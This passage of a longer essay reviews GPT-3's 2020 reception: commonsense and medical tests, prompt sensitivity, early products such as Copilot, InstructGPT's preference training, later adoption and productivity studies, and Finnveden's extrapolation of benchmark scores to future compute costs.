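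GPT-3's absurd answers to Lacker's nonsense questions are weak evidence that it could not recognise nonsense. Every question in the prompt had a sensible answer, so the most likely continuation was another confident answer. Lacker pointed this out and expected better prompts to help. The prompt is less likely to explain the errors in counting and tracking objects, because those questions were clear and had definite answers.

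### Marcus and Davis's stories

In the August 2020 MIT Technology Review article *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued that GPT-3's grasp of reality was too poor for anyone to trust what it wrote. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their tests. Each prompt was the start of a short story, and they judged whether GPT-3's continuation made sense. In the best-known test, GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead" after a prompt in which a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it, smells nothing and drinks it.

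Marcus and Davis (2020) published the complete results separately in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. Of 157 tests, they counted 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They rightly called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be difficult, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped every prompt that the game handled well, without recording how many.

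The list is more informative about how much GPT-3's answers depended on its settings. At a "temperature" of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, while at higher temperatures it chooses partly at random. Marcus and Davis had nearly every prompt run both ways. The table summarises four of their stories, with their verdicts.

| Start of the story | Temperature zero | Partly random |
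|---|---|---|
| Someone drinks juice with bleach in it | The drinker is in hospital (success) | The drinker gulps it down and it tastes fine (flawed) |
| Someone drinks cranberry juice with grape juice in it | The drinker is dead (failure) | A brother looks on in alarm (failure) |
| Someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette | The butt gets stuck in the glass (success) | Someone founds a cremation association (failure) |
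| A table is too wide for a doorway | Someone saws the door in half (failure) | Someone has to take the table apart (success) |

In the first 45 tests, the testers judged GPT-3 successful in 14 of 23 runs at temperature zero but in only 2 of 22 partly random runs. Some failures therefore came from how the software chose tokens. For the lemonade and table tests, the magazine article printed only the failed version, though it linked to the full list.

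Some of Marcus and Davis's verdicts were also harsh. In one story, a diner who has no spoon tries to drink soup with a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner borrow a neighbour's spoon, and they marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. The blogger nostalgebraist, who was not enthusiastic about GPT-3, objected that they had set up surreal scenes and then penalised surreal continuations. The grape-juice failure still counts despite these objections. It occurred at both settings, and nothing in the story suggests that the drink is poisonous, except perhaps the mention of sniffing it, since stories seldom include such a detail without a reason.

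### Nabla's medical trial

Nabla, a French health-technology company, tested GPT-3 on tasks that a clinic might give it. *Doctor GPT-3* (Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire, October 2020) reported on six of them, from booking appointments to diagnosis. OpenAI's guidelines warned that medical uses were high-stakes, and they did not support using GPT-3 for diagnosis.

GPT-3 could hold a conversation about an appointment, but it offered a patient a 7 p.m. slot despite a 6 p.m. limit set a few messages earlier. Given a four-page table of insurance benefits, it found the patient's charge for an X-ray but could not add the charges for several examinations. Its summaries of medical documents were dangerously oversimplified. It answered some questions about drugs correctly and others incorrectly, all in equally fluent sentences and without references that a doctor could check. In tests of diagnosis, it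 overlooked a child's fever, mentioned a rash that she did not have, and missed a blood clot in another patient's lungs.

The worst answer came in a test of mental-health support, when GPT-3 told a simulated patient that suicide was a good idea. The Register put that exchange in the headline of *Researchers made an OpenAI GPT-3 medical chatbot as an experiment* (2020). Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, had read a draft of Nabla's post. According to The Next Web's *Facebook's chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is 'not very good'* (2020), he thought GPT-3 was poor at answering questions and at dialogue, and that other approaches did both better.

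Riera and colleagues published selected conversations without saying how many they had run, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. They hardly needed one for their purpose, because a single answer that encourages suicide is enough to rule out unsupervised use. They concluded that several specialised models still beat one general model in medicine. This was fair in 2020, though Nabla had a commercial interest in specialised medical software.

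### Whether a failed prompt shows a missing ability

Gwern Branwen (2020) told other users in July that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." When GPT-3 failed, Branwen had nearly always found a prompt and settings that worked. Arram Sabeti, another early user, also argued in *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020) that a failure proves only that one prompt did not work.

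Branwen suspected four other causes of a failure before concluding that a language model could not do a task. The prompt might be poor, or the limit on its length might leave out text that the model needed. The tokens might hide letters or digits that mattered, or random sampling might have spoiled an answer the model would usually get right. There was some hard evidence for this view from WiC, a test of word meanings. Brown and colleagues had found no phrasing that got GPT-3 above chance, but Branwen reported that better prompts raised the score above 70%.

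GPT-3's answer to one of Lacker's nonsense questions, for example, changed when the prompt did. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI added an introduction saying that the AI answers normal questions but replies "yo be real" to nonsense, followed by two examples. When Sabeti (2020), in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, asked again how many bonks are in a quoit, GPT-3 answered "yo be real", because the new text had made that reply the most likely continuation.

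Sabeti expanded the prompt and tried more questions. GPT-3 flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions, including one about the number of eyes on a foot, and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Its responses were sensitive to the examples in the prompt. It rejected a question about how a hard drive works, apparently because both of the examples that began with "how" were nonsense. Adding two sensible "how" questions to the prompt fixed this. But GPT-3 still rejected a question about why Hawaii has so many rainbows, which resembled a nonsense example about rainbows and Hawaii.

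Davis suspected that GPT-3 was separating common questions from unusual ones, rather than sense from nonsense. Davis (2022) ran a small test that added a third option, "I don't know". GPT-3 labeled as nonsense an odd question with a clear answer, whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system (there are nine muses and eight planets). Davis thought it did better than chance but was "certainly not reliable".

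Marcus and Davis had anticipated the argument about prompts in MIT Technology Review. They showed that GPT-3 gave the right answer about grape juice when a longer prompt asked whether the mixture was dangerous or safe. They objected that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. Anyone who can recognise the successful prompt already knows the answer. A model that guesses between "dangerous" and "safe" will also be right half the time, so one success on a two-way question proves very little. Branwen's rule therefore works best for answers that are hard to produce by luck, such as a correct program.

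Even a good prompt may not be dependable. When GPT-3 rejected the question about bonks with "yo be real", the first word of that reply had a probability of 36%, compared with 17.5% for the next most likely word. At temperature zero it would give that reply every time, but with random sampling only about one time in three. Brown and colleagues had made a similar point about misuse. If a propaganda program writes coherently 99% of the time, somebody still has to read everything to catch the other 1%, which limits how far the operation can grow. A clinic or law firm using a program with that error rate would also need somebody to check all its output.

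Branwen and the critics were partly answering different questions. Branwen's point mattered to forecasters because a hidden ability is good evidence about what later training might bring out. Someone deciding whether to use GPT-3 in 2020 needed to know how often it failed on ordinary requests, which neither side had measured.

### The view that the GPT-3 paper was disappointing

Before outsiders could use GPT-3, nostalgebraist (2020) argued that the GPT-3 paper was a disappointment. Although an enthusiastic user of GPT-2 who ran a Tumblr bot built on it, nostalgebraist complained that GPT-3 was "just a bigger GPT-2", with no new idea in its design. The original Transformer had improved language models so much that researchers had to replace the GLUE tests with SuperGLUE. GPT-3, despite its size, still trailed the best fine-tuned systems on SuperGLUE.

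Branwen replied that these were a fussy reviewer's complaints and did not address what was important about the paper. Later in the exchange, nostalgebraist saw a case for prompting as a flexible general tool, which benchmark scores would not capture. GPT-3 was accurately described as a larger GPT-2, and this similarity made the result informative for forecasting, because a new design would have made it unclear how much of the improvement came from size.

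A later post by nostalgebraist, *larger language models may disappoint you*, identified a weaker point in the enthusiasts' case. The enthusiasts expected the next increase in size to make models meaningfully more intelligent because the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had done so. That step was a single observation, and the smooth loss curves could not serve as a second.

### What later reduced the flaws

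In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) ran 80 of their stories through an updated GPT-3. It succeeded on 50%, compared with 45% in 2020, which they called a slight improvement. It also failed a sum about frogs on a log that it had got right before. The real improvement was probably larger than five points, because the 2020 figure combined both settings, while the 2022 run used only a partly random one. On the first 22 stories in the new list, they judged 8 runs successful, compared with 2 of 22 partly random runs of nearly the same stories in 2020.

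Larger models and further training after text prediction reduced errors about what is plausible in everyday situations. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 95% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the likely ending to a passage, up from GPT-3's 79%. GPT-4's training used nearly 70 times as much compute, but OpenAI also changed the data and methods, so scale alone does not explain the improvement.

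The errors in multi-step problems had a simpler remedy, which was to have GPT-3 write out the intermediate steps. GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can do little work on a problem if it answers immediately. When it writes out the steps, it can use each one to produce the next. Some users discovered this in 2020 by having GPT-3 solve problems in dialogue. In 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google named the method chain-of-thought prompting. With eight worked examples that included the reasoning, the largest PaLM model solved 57% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 18% when the examples gave only the answers. Kojima and colleagues found a similar effect in a 2022 version of GPT-3, whose score on those problems rose from 10% to 41% when they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. This was the best support for Branwen's view, because adding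 a few words revealed an ability that the usual prompts had not shown.

Developers then trained models to reason this way without being prompted to. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model tries many solutions to problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this alone had raised a model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. The method works less well on questions such as whether a story makes sense, because their answers are harder to check.

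With tools, models no longer had to do some things from memory. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its o4-mini model scored 92.7% on that year's edition of the same competition by itself and 99.5% when it could run programs. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 38% correctly without searching, and a version that searched the web answered 90% correctly. The price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, GPT-3's successor, also fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford HAI's 2025 index.

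### Flaws that outlasted these remedies

Models from 2024 and 2025 still gave confident answers to questions they could not answer, though newer models may do this less. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued that most benchmarks encourage this by giving no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI's comparison of two models on SimpleQA, without web search, supports their argument. The o4-mini model almost never declined to answer, and it was right 24% of the time and wrong 75% of the time. A small version of GPT-5 declined about half the questions, and it was right 22% of the time and wrong 26% of the time. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, though the GPT-5 model would serve most users better.

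Answers also still depended on wording in unpredictable ways. In 2025, Meincke and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania put difficult science questions to two versions of GPT-4o 100 times each. Polite phrasing helped on some questions and hurt on others, and they found no way to tell in advance which. Long conversations also remained a problem. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models in 2025 and found that performance fell by 39% on average when the user revealed a task over several messages instead of all at once. The models' best attempts were only slightly worse, so most of the loss came from inconsistency between attempts.

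Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that larger models expressed fewer openly racist stereotypes than smaller ones, but still assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs based on their dialect alone.

Language models' medical knowledge improved greatly, but this did not by itself make them useful to patients. In a 2025 experiment by Bean and colleagues at Oxford, 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems and decided what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models given the full descriptions named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People who consulted those models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Users often left out important details and sometimes ignored a correct suggestion.

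## Users' trials and early products

*The Scaling Hypothesis* noted that OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, published in May 2020, drew "remarkably little interest from researchers" and hardly any public discussion. Over the next two months, OpenAI let people outside the company use the same model. By the end of July, the BBC and the New York Times had both covered it.

### Why access changed opinion

On 11 June 2020, OpenAI opened a private trial of an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another over the internet. Users sent GPT-3 some text and received a continuation, whose length and randomness they could adjust. OpenAI (2020) described this as a "text in, text out" interface for virtually any task in English. OpenAI kept the model on its own computers, partly because few organisations could have run it and partly to be able to cut off anyone who misused it.

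Some experts had misjudged the paper because they didn't expect anyone to work by prompting. In nostalgebraist's experience, spending a few days preparing labelled data for a task gave better results than any method without it. Prompting also took time, usually worked less well and needed far more computing power. nostalgebraist saw the few-shot results as a way of studying the model, and later admitted being "blindsided" by the API. It let people with only a vague idea and no data test that idea in minutes.

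OpenAI did not give everyone who asked access to GPT-3. According to Synced (2020), Gary Marcus asked repeatedly without success. By September, when it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications (OpenAI, 2020). The early reports came from people OpenAI had admitted, who were not a random sample of future users.

### Creative writing

Branwen spent a week in June using GPT-3 to write poems, puns, dialogue and literary parodies. To compare it with GPT-2, Branwen estimated how many outputs a user had to read to find one worth showing. For poetry, this was a few hundred with the smallest GPT-2, 50 to 100 with the largest, and about five, perhaps as few as three, with GPT-3. Branwen had fine-tuned GPT-2 on poetry but only prompted GPT-3, so the comparison if anything favored GPT-2.

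Branwen made these estimates alone, knowing which model had written each text. The figure for GPT-3 applied only "once the prompt is dialed in", so it left out everything discarded while Branwen was working on the prompt.

Max Woolf, a programmer who had built popular tools for GPT-2, made a similar comparison on his blog, minimaxir (2020). He had GPT-2 and GPT-3 write humorous tweets and judged 30–40% of GPT-3's usable, compared with 5–10% of GPT-2's. That is a three- to eightfold improvement, while Branwen's figures imply a ten- to thirtyfold one. Both found a large gain, but its size depended on the task and on what the judge would accept.

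Arram Sabeti, the early user who had taught GPT-3 to flag nonsense, published one set of stories without picking the best ones. He gave GPT-3 the same title and invented author under four different introductions, and published the first five stories from each. Four of the 24 attempts produced something other than a story, such as a copyright notice, and he left those out. Sabeti thought the introduction "Here is an award winning short story" led to more polished prose than the less flattering ones.

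### Code, drafting and search

In July, the web developer Sharif Shameem gave the demonstration that made GPT-3 famous, in which it produced the code for a web page from a plain description. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* (2020) quotes one of his prompts, "a button that looks like a watermelon". The games programmer John Carmack wrote that the discovery gave him "a slight shiver". According to Branwen, the code often worked or needed only small repairs. Shameem founded a company, Debuild, based on the idea, and told Business Insider that such tools would increase the number of programmers.

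Ordinary software did part of the work in some demonstrations. The designer Jordan Singer built a plug-in that created app screens from descriptions. Given a few examples, GPT-3 wrote a simple text outline of the screen, and Singer's code turned the outline into a design with photographs and icons from existing libraries. A viewer could easily credit the language model with all of it.

Paras Chopra built a tool that looked like a search engine, in which GPT-3 answered a question and gave the address of a web page as its source. GPT-3 produced both the answer and the address from memory, so the page might not exist or support the claim. According to VentureBeat, companies that tried the API before its launch included the search software company Algolia, the legal research company Casetext and the study-aid company Quizlet.

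Most early drafting tools turned a short text into a longer one. Robert Dale's *GPT-3: What's it good for?* (2020), a survey of commercial uses, lists services that expanded notes into emails, product descriptions into advertisements and brief job descriptions into full ones. The user could accept, edit or reject each result.

### What selection hides

Most of these results reached the public as single successes. If each output is usable with probability *p*, and a user makes *k* independent attempts, the chance of at least one usable output is

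$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds one time in five has a 67% chance of producing at least one good output in five attempts. A model that succeeds one time in a hundred has a 63% chance in a hundred attempts. Someone who sees only the best output can't tell these models apart, although the second requires twenty times as much reading.

In September 2020, the Guardian printed an essay headlined "A robot wrote this entire article", which its editors had assembled from the best parts of eight generated essays. The newspaper compared this to editing a human writer's work, a comparison Dale found rather insulting to its human contributors. Woolf pointed out that demonstrations on social media often hid the prompt, so viewers couldn't repeat them or see how much help the model had received.

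Choosing among the model's drafts also costs money, mostly in staff time. OpenAI's planned prices, as Dale reports them, included 2 million tokens for $100 a month. At that rate, a 500-word draft cost about 4 cents and five drafts about 18 cents. Reading five drafts takes around ten minutes at 250 words a minute, and most employers pay far more than 18 cents for ten minutes of work. Woolf thought that a failure rate of 60–70% made GPT-3 plainly unsuitable for a finished product, and that writing a piece of code by hand might be quicker than waiting for three attempts.

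Selection works only if the user can recognise a good output, which is easy for an advertising slogan and much harder for a factual answer. Dale concluded that GPT-3 was a poor fit for any use where the truth of the output mattered. That rule is too strict when checking an answer is easier than finding it, and code turned out to be the most important such case.

### Press and academic reaction

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to lower expectations in July. He wrote that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much" and that the model made "very silly mistakes", though he also called it an early glimpse of a technology that would change the world. MIT Technology Review likewise praised the engineering but denied that the model was intelligent. Headlines elsewhere were more alarming, and the Telegraph told readers to worry more about machine-written text than about faked videos. Dale noted that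 the articles were usually more careful than their headlines.

Academic opinion varied more widely. *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, by Askell, Chalmers and colleagues, collected nine short responses in July. David Chalmers thought GPT-3 was one of the most important AI systems yet produced, while Shannon Vallor argued that it did none of the sustained work that understanding requires. In *Can GPT-3 Pass a Writer's Turing Test?*, the literary scholars Elkins and Chun (2020) were impressed by its imitations of authors, though it sometimes failed at much simpler tasks. At the October workshop that Tamkin and colleagues summarised, one participant called GPT-3 "completely alien" and thought it was the first system for which asking about general intelligence was not a stupid question.

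### The first products

The first substantial figures came in March 2021, nine months after the launch, when OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* reported that more than 300 applications were using the model and that it was generating an average of 4.5 billion words a day. Tens of thousands of developers were building on the API, many without a background in AI or software.

Those figures showed that people wanted to try the product. The average of 15 million words per application per day included every draft that users threw away, and OpenAI did not say how many people used the applications or paid for them.

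OpenAI also gave no breakdown by type of use. AI Business' *GPT-3 milestone marks change of focus for text generation models* said most of the output was for commercial applications, but gave no percentages. The most visible uses were copywriting, games such as AI Dungeon, and text written to or by customers. Viable, for example, summarised customer feedback, and Fable Studio used GPT-3 to write dialogue for a character in a virtual-reality story.

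A year later, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper classified a sample of requests that customers had typed into the API's website. About 46% asked for new text, 12% were open questions, 11% asked for ideas, 11% asked for rewriting or summarising, and 8% were conversation. The sample excluded requests from finished applications, so it describes people's experiments better than it describes the 4.5 billion words.

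Evidence that the products worked came mainly from the companies selling them. Algolia reported that at least 91% of the answers its search tool returned were right when tested on 2.1 million news articles, and that the tool answered complex questions four times as often as BERT. In its announcement, Algolia did not say how it had chosen the questions or how many went unanswered.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) later provided a better measurement by studying a company that gave its customer support staff a tool based on one of OpenAI's GPT models, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The tool suggested replies, and the staff decided whether to send them. The company introduced it to different teams at different times, which allowed a comparison between staff who had it and those who were still waiting. Among more than 5,000 workers, the tool raised problems solved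 per hour by 14% on average. The gain was 34% for the least skilled and newest workers, and close to zero for the most experienced. The model was of roughly GPT-3's generation, but the benefit depended on people checking the replies and on further training with the company's own conversations.

### Codex and GitHub Copilot

Code can be checked partly by running automated tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI used this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced Codex. They further trained GPT-3 models of up to 12 billion parameters on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, a code-sharing website. To test the models, they wrote 164 new programming problems, called HumanEval. Each problem had a description of a function and a set of tests, about eight on average, and a solution counted only if it passed all of them.

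They reported the share of problems that a model solved in at least one of *k* attempts. To estimate it, they generated *n* solutions to each problem, usually 200, counted the number *c* that were correct, and calculated

$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over problems of } \left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* solutions picked at random from the *n* are all wrong. With this measure, readers can see how many attempts a correct solution was selected from, which demonstrations had not shown.

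| Model | Parameters | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 model without extra code training | 12 billion | 0% | – |
| GPT-J (an open model trained partly on code) | 6 billion | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex | 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex | 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 59.5% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |

Size helped, since the 12-billion-parameter Codex solved more than twice as many problems in one attempt as the 300-million-parameter version. But relevant training data mattered at least as much. A GPT-3 model the same size as the largest Codex solved none of the problems, and the small Codex beat an open model twenty times larger.

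Codex had a 28.8% chance of solving a problem per attempt, but it left more than a quarter of the problems unsolved after 100 attempts. It would almost certainly have solved them all if they had been equally hard, so some problems were beyond it. A further-trained version solved 77.5% of the problems when the team used tests to choose among 100 solutions, but users seldom have a complete set of tests in advance. When the team chose by the probability the model assigned to each solution, the figure fell to 44.5%. Codex also struggled with longer instructions, and each extra step in a description cut the success rate by a factor of about two or three.

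GitHub, which Microsoft owns, released a preview of Copilot on 29 June 2021. Copilot used Codex to suggest the next line or function while a programmer typed. OpenAI (2021) made an improved Codex available through its API that August. Copilot suited an unreliable model well because programmers could ignore a bad suggestion in a second or two, whereas users have to read a bad email before rejecting it. GitHub reported in 2023 that programmers accepted nearly 30% of Copilot's suggestions, about the success rate that Woolf had thought too low for a product.

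Pearce and colleagues had Copilot complete 89 programs in which a security mistake was likely, and reported in 2021 that about 40% of the resulting code was vulnerable.

The first controlled studies had conflicting results on whether Copilot saved time. Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022) had 24 people program with Copilot and with an ordinary code-completion tool. Copilot did not reliably make them faster or more successful, but most preferred it because it gave them a starting point. Some had trouble understanding and repairing the code it wrote.

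Peng and colleagues at Microsoft, GitHub and MIT found a much larger effect in a 2022 experiment. They recruited 95 freelance programmers, gave Copilot to 45 of them chosen at random, and asked everyone to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a reduction of 55.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 89%. A web server is close to an ideal task for Copilot, since GitHub holds thousands of examples and the programmer doesn't have to fit the code into an existing system.

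Experiments during ordinary work found a smaller gain. Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three randomised trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with access to Copilot completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 points, and less experienced developers gained the most. The trials counted pieces of code submitted for inclusion in a product. This is a reasonable measure of how much developers produced, but it doesn't measure the value of what they produced.

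### InstructGPT and the limits of size

In February 2021, MIT Technology Review (2021) wrote that GPT-3 did nothing really new but showed "that size can be everything". OpenAI's own experiments a year later made that claim hard to defend.

The original GPT-3 often misread a plain request because it was trying to continue a document. When OpenAI asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a list of similar requests, as though it were continuing a worksheet. Users had learned to avoid this by writing prompts that looked like the start of the answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained the model to respond to the request itself. They hired about 40 contractors and proceeded in three steps:

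1. Contractors wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples.
2. For about 33,000 other prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. The fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 further prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to earn higher scores.

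The reward model learned from pairs of answers to the same prompt *x*. If contractors preferred answer *y*<sub>w</sub> to answer *y*<sub>l</sub>, training reduced

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where *r* is the score and σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. A lead of one point means that the reward model expects people to prefer that answer about 73% of the time. In the last step, OpenAI also subtracted a penalty when the model's answers drifted too far from those of the fine-tuned version. Without it, the model could have found odd texts that scored well but that no person would like.

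Raters compared answers to customers' prompts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

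For the largest model, this extra training took about 65 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of what GPT-3's original training had used. That figure does not include the cost of the contractors' work.

Size had therefore not been enough to make GPT-3 easy to use, but the result doesn't show that size was unimportant. Raters judged how well an answer met a request, and a small model can follow instructions without knowing much. Larger InstructGPT models still did better than smaller ones, and InstructGPT initially lost some ground on reading-comprehension and translation benchmarks. The natural interpretation is that text prediction had given the model abilities that ordinary users could not easily use until it was trained on human preferences. A forecaster who followed only the loss curve would have missed the improvement because it came from changing what the model was trained to do.

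InstructGPT became the default in OpenAI's API in January 2022. OpenAI used nearly the same method for ChatGPT, which brought language models to a mass audience after its release that November.

### Adoption and productivity in 2026

OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Writing remained the main use at work. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that it accounted for about 40% of work-related messages, and that about two-thirds of all writing requests asked for changes to text the user had supplied.

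Businesses have adopted AI more slowly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) puts the share of American firms using it at 22%, up from 18% eight months earlier. Large companies are further ahead. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion said they were extending their use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of surveyed firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

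Users' impressions are a poor measure of how much a tool helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI tools allowed on a random half. The tools made them 19% slower, but afterwards they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and saw signs of a speed-up, but considered the estimate unreliable, partly because some programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

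More code also does not mean proportionately more software in use. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools had increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

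## Forecasts that extended the measured curves

By the end of 2020, forecasters had OpenAI's loss curves, GPT-3's scores at eight sizes and half a year of users' reports. Some extended the curves to models nobody had built yet. They wanted to know what another thousandfold increase in compute would bring, what it would cost and whether anyone would pay for it.

### From test scores to dollars

The researcher Lukas Finnveden made the most thorough attempt that December, in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). He started with the few-shot scores that Brown and colleagues had reported in 11 categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. To make tests with different chance levels comparable, he placed each score on a scale from chance to the best possible result:

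$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{\text{maximum} - \text{chance}}$$

If the maximum is 100%, a raw score of 70% becomes 60% on a test with four options and 40% on a test with two. Finnveden partly guessed the maximums. Where he had a human score, he set the maximum about 5% above it. For translation, he guessed a maximum BLEU score of 55, which put GPT-3's 39.2 for French into English 71% of the way to the maximum.

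Finnveden then averaged over categories instead of individual benchmarks. Arithmetic had ten benchmarks, more than any other category, so its late jump had made the overall average bend sharply upwards at the largest model. Weighting the categories equally removed most of that bend. This was a reasonable choice, but the trend looks steady partly because of it. As he acknowledged, it also gave a single set of analogy questions as much weight as the eight tasks of SuperGLUE combined.

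Most charts of GPT-3's results have model size on the horizontal axis. Finnveden thought this was misleading because all eight models were trained on the same amount of text, which by Kaplan's rule favoured the small ones. A line through the scores would therefore rise too slowly. He plotted scores against loss instead, since loss reflects both a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on.

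This works only if two models with the same loss do equally well on the benchmarks, even when one is small and trained on more data and the other is large and trained on less. Finnveden assumed this was true of GPT-like Transformers and hoped that exceptions on individual benchmarks would average out. He plotted the loss on a logarithmic scale, so he could use Kaplan's power laws to relabel the same axis in parameters, tokens or FLOP.

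On this chart, most categories rose in a fairly straight line and at similar rates. Arithmetic, word scrambles and the adversarial test ANLI stayed flat and then rose late. Finnveden fitted straight lines to the regular categories, and S-shaped curves to every category except ANLI. A standard S-curve is

$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(x - x_0)}}$$

where *x* increases as the loss falls, *x*<sub>0</sub> is the point at which the score is halfway to its maximum, and *k* is the steepness.

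The choice of curve matters most near the maximum score. If a score stands at 50% and rises by ten points with each tenfold increase in compute, a straight line reaches 90% after four more tenfold increases. An S-curve with the same slope at 50% reaches 90% after five and a half, or about 30 times more compute than the straight line. Finnveden preferred the S-curves as a best guess, though he suspected that they were slightly pessimistic.

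This S-curve is also symmetrical, so a score approaches the maximum at the same rate as it rises from chance. There is no obvious reason why the two rates should match. In 2022, Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula that joins several power laws and does not require this symmetry. Finnveden replied that his data might be too noisy to fit the last segment separately.

To convert loss into compute, he had to choose between Kaplan's formulas, which contradict each other beyond about a trillion parameters. He used the one that required more compute and assumed that larger models would be trained on each piece of text only once. Under these assumptions, ten times the compute allows a model 3.8 times as large to be trained on 2.7 times as much text. Another set of constants from the same paper raised his compute estimates two- to fivefold, and he treated that difference as the minimum uncertainty.

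Finnveden priced compute at 2.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per dollar, so $1 billion would buy about 760 times GPT-3's training compute. At that price, GPT-3 would have cost $1.3 million, but most estimates at the time were near $5 million. The dollar figures were therefore uncertain by a factor of about four before any extrapolation.

### What Finnveden concluded

The table shows when Finnveden thought a single model would come close to the maximum on these benchmarks. The costs for 100-fold and 10,000-fold increases are calculated from his price.

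| Compute relative to GPT-3 | Would scores be close to the maximum? | Cost at 2020 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | He would be somewhat surprised | about $0.1 billion |
| 1,000 times | About the least that it would take | about $1 billion |
| 10,000 times | Possibly | about $10 billion |
| 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | More likely than not | $100 billion to $1 trillion |

He then estimated that better software might lower the last cost figure about tenfold, to $10–100 billion, even allowing for possible data shortages. Cheaper hardware over the next five to ten years might lower it further, to $1–10 billion.

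Because average performance had improved steadily, Finnveden thought it less likely that scaling alone would produce a sudden jump across many tasks, or that progress would suddenly stop. Performance on arithmetic had jumped, but he attributed this to arithmetic being a narrow skill that is easy once a model has learned the trick.

He did not expect a shortage of text to stop the trend soon. The largest public collection of web pages held slightly more than a trillion tokens. Google had scanned over 40 million books, which would add nearly 4 trillion words at 90,000 words each. He estimated that developers could find at least ten times as much text as the web collection held, though the extra text might be less useful. He was right about the quantity, since Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024.

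The price of running such a model worried him more. GPT-3 cost one cent for 250 tokens, or about 180 words. If price rose in proportion to size, a model 180 times larger would cost a cent per word, about the same as paying someone $10 an hour to write 15 words a minute. That price would have ruled out many small jobs. Instead, prices fell much faster than models grew. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 at $10 per million output tokens, or about 0.0014 cents per word, although customers also pay for the reasoning the model writes before its answer.

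Finnveden expected that developers could quite easily adapt a model with near-maximum scores to customer service, telemarketing, the routine work of personal and research assistants, and routine programming. He added that deploying it could still take years, and he did not think it would be enough to automate most of the economy. None of the tests gave much direct evidence about whether a model could plan for the long term, understand a particular person or come up with new scientific ideas.

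He also marked on his chart the median parameter count for transformative AI from Ajeya Cotra's draft report, and found it close to where the scores approached their maximum.

### How the curves fared against PaLM and GPT-4

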